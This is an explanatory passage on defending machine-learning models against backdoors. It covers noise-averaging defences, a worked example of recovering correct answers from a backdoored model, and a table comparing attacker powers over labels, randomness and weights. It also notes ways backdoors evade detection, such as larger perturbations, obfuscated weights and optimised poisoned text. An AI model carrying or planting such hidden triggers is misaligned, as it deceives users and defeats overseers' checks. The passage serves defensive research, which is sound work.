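If some backdoors can't be detected, defenders may do better to make them useless. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a method that adds different random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's answers. A trigger that depends on a tiny, precise change then has little effect. The model stays accurate only if the right answer doesn't change too abruptly between similar inputs. The defender also needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes, and too much noise makes the model useless.

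Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use known structure in the correct answers. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model answers 99 when the input is 5. A user who doesn't trust the model can pick a random number such as 2, ask for the answers to 7 and 2, and subtract:

> f(5) = f(7) − f(2) = 21 − 6 = 15

With a suitable random choice, each question looks like any other, so the attacker can't make it contain the trigger. Repeating this with other random numbers guards against the model's occasional mistakes. The user needs only black-box access, so the approach would work even on a closed model.

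The 2024 proofs cover tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and some others with a simple mathematical structure. They have no obvious equivalent for writing an essay or a computer program, because nobody can work out the right answer to one request by combining the answers to two random ones.

### Who controls the weights, the randomness and the data

These results are compatible because they give the attacker different powers.

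| What the attacker controls | What the proofs show | What open training adds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the labels of poisoned examples | A defender with enough labelled triggers can learn the trigger rule | The poisoned examples are in the published data |
| Only the random numbers | For some simple networks, no efficient test can find the backdoor | Searching the data finds nothing, but public random numbers stop the developer from planting this backdoor |
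| The finished weights | Queries can't find the backdoor in any kind of model, and with obfuscation, inspecting the weights can't either | A full replay shows that the declared training did not produce the weights |

An outsider who poisons web pages has only the powers in the first row. An insider may have the powers in any row, depending on their job, and a dishonest developer has all of them.

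A full replay with public random numbers would therefore stop a dishonest developer from editing the weights or choosing convenient random numbers. The developer would have to put any backdoor in the published data or code, where other people could look for it. The impossibility proofs for weights and randomness would no longer apply. But people might still not find the backdoor, because the developer could use optimised text of the kind that Kaneko's theorem does not cover.
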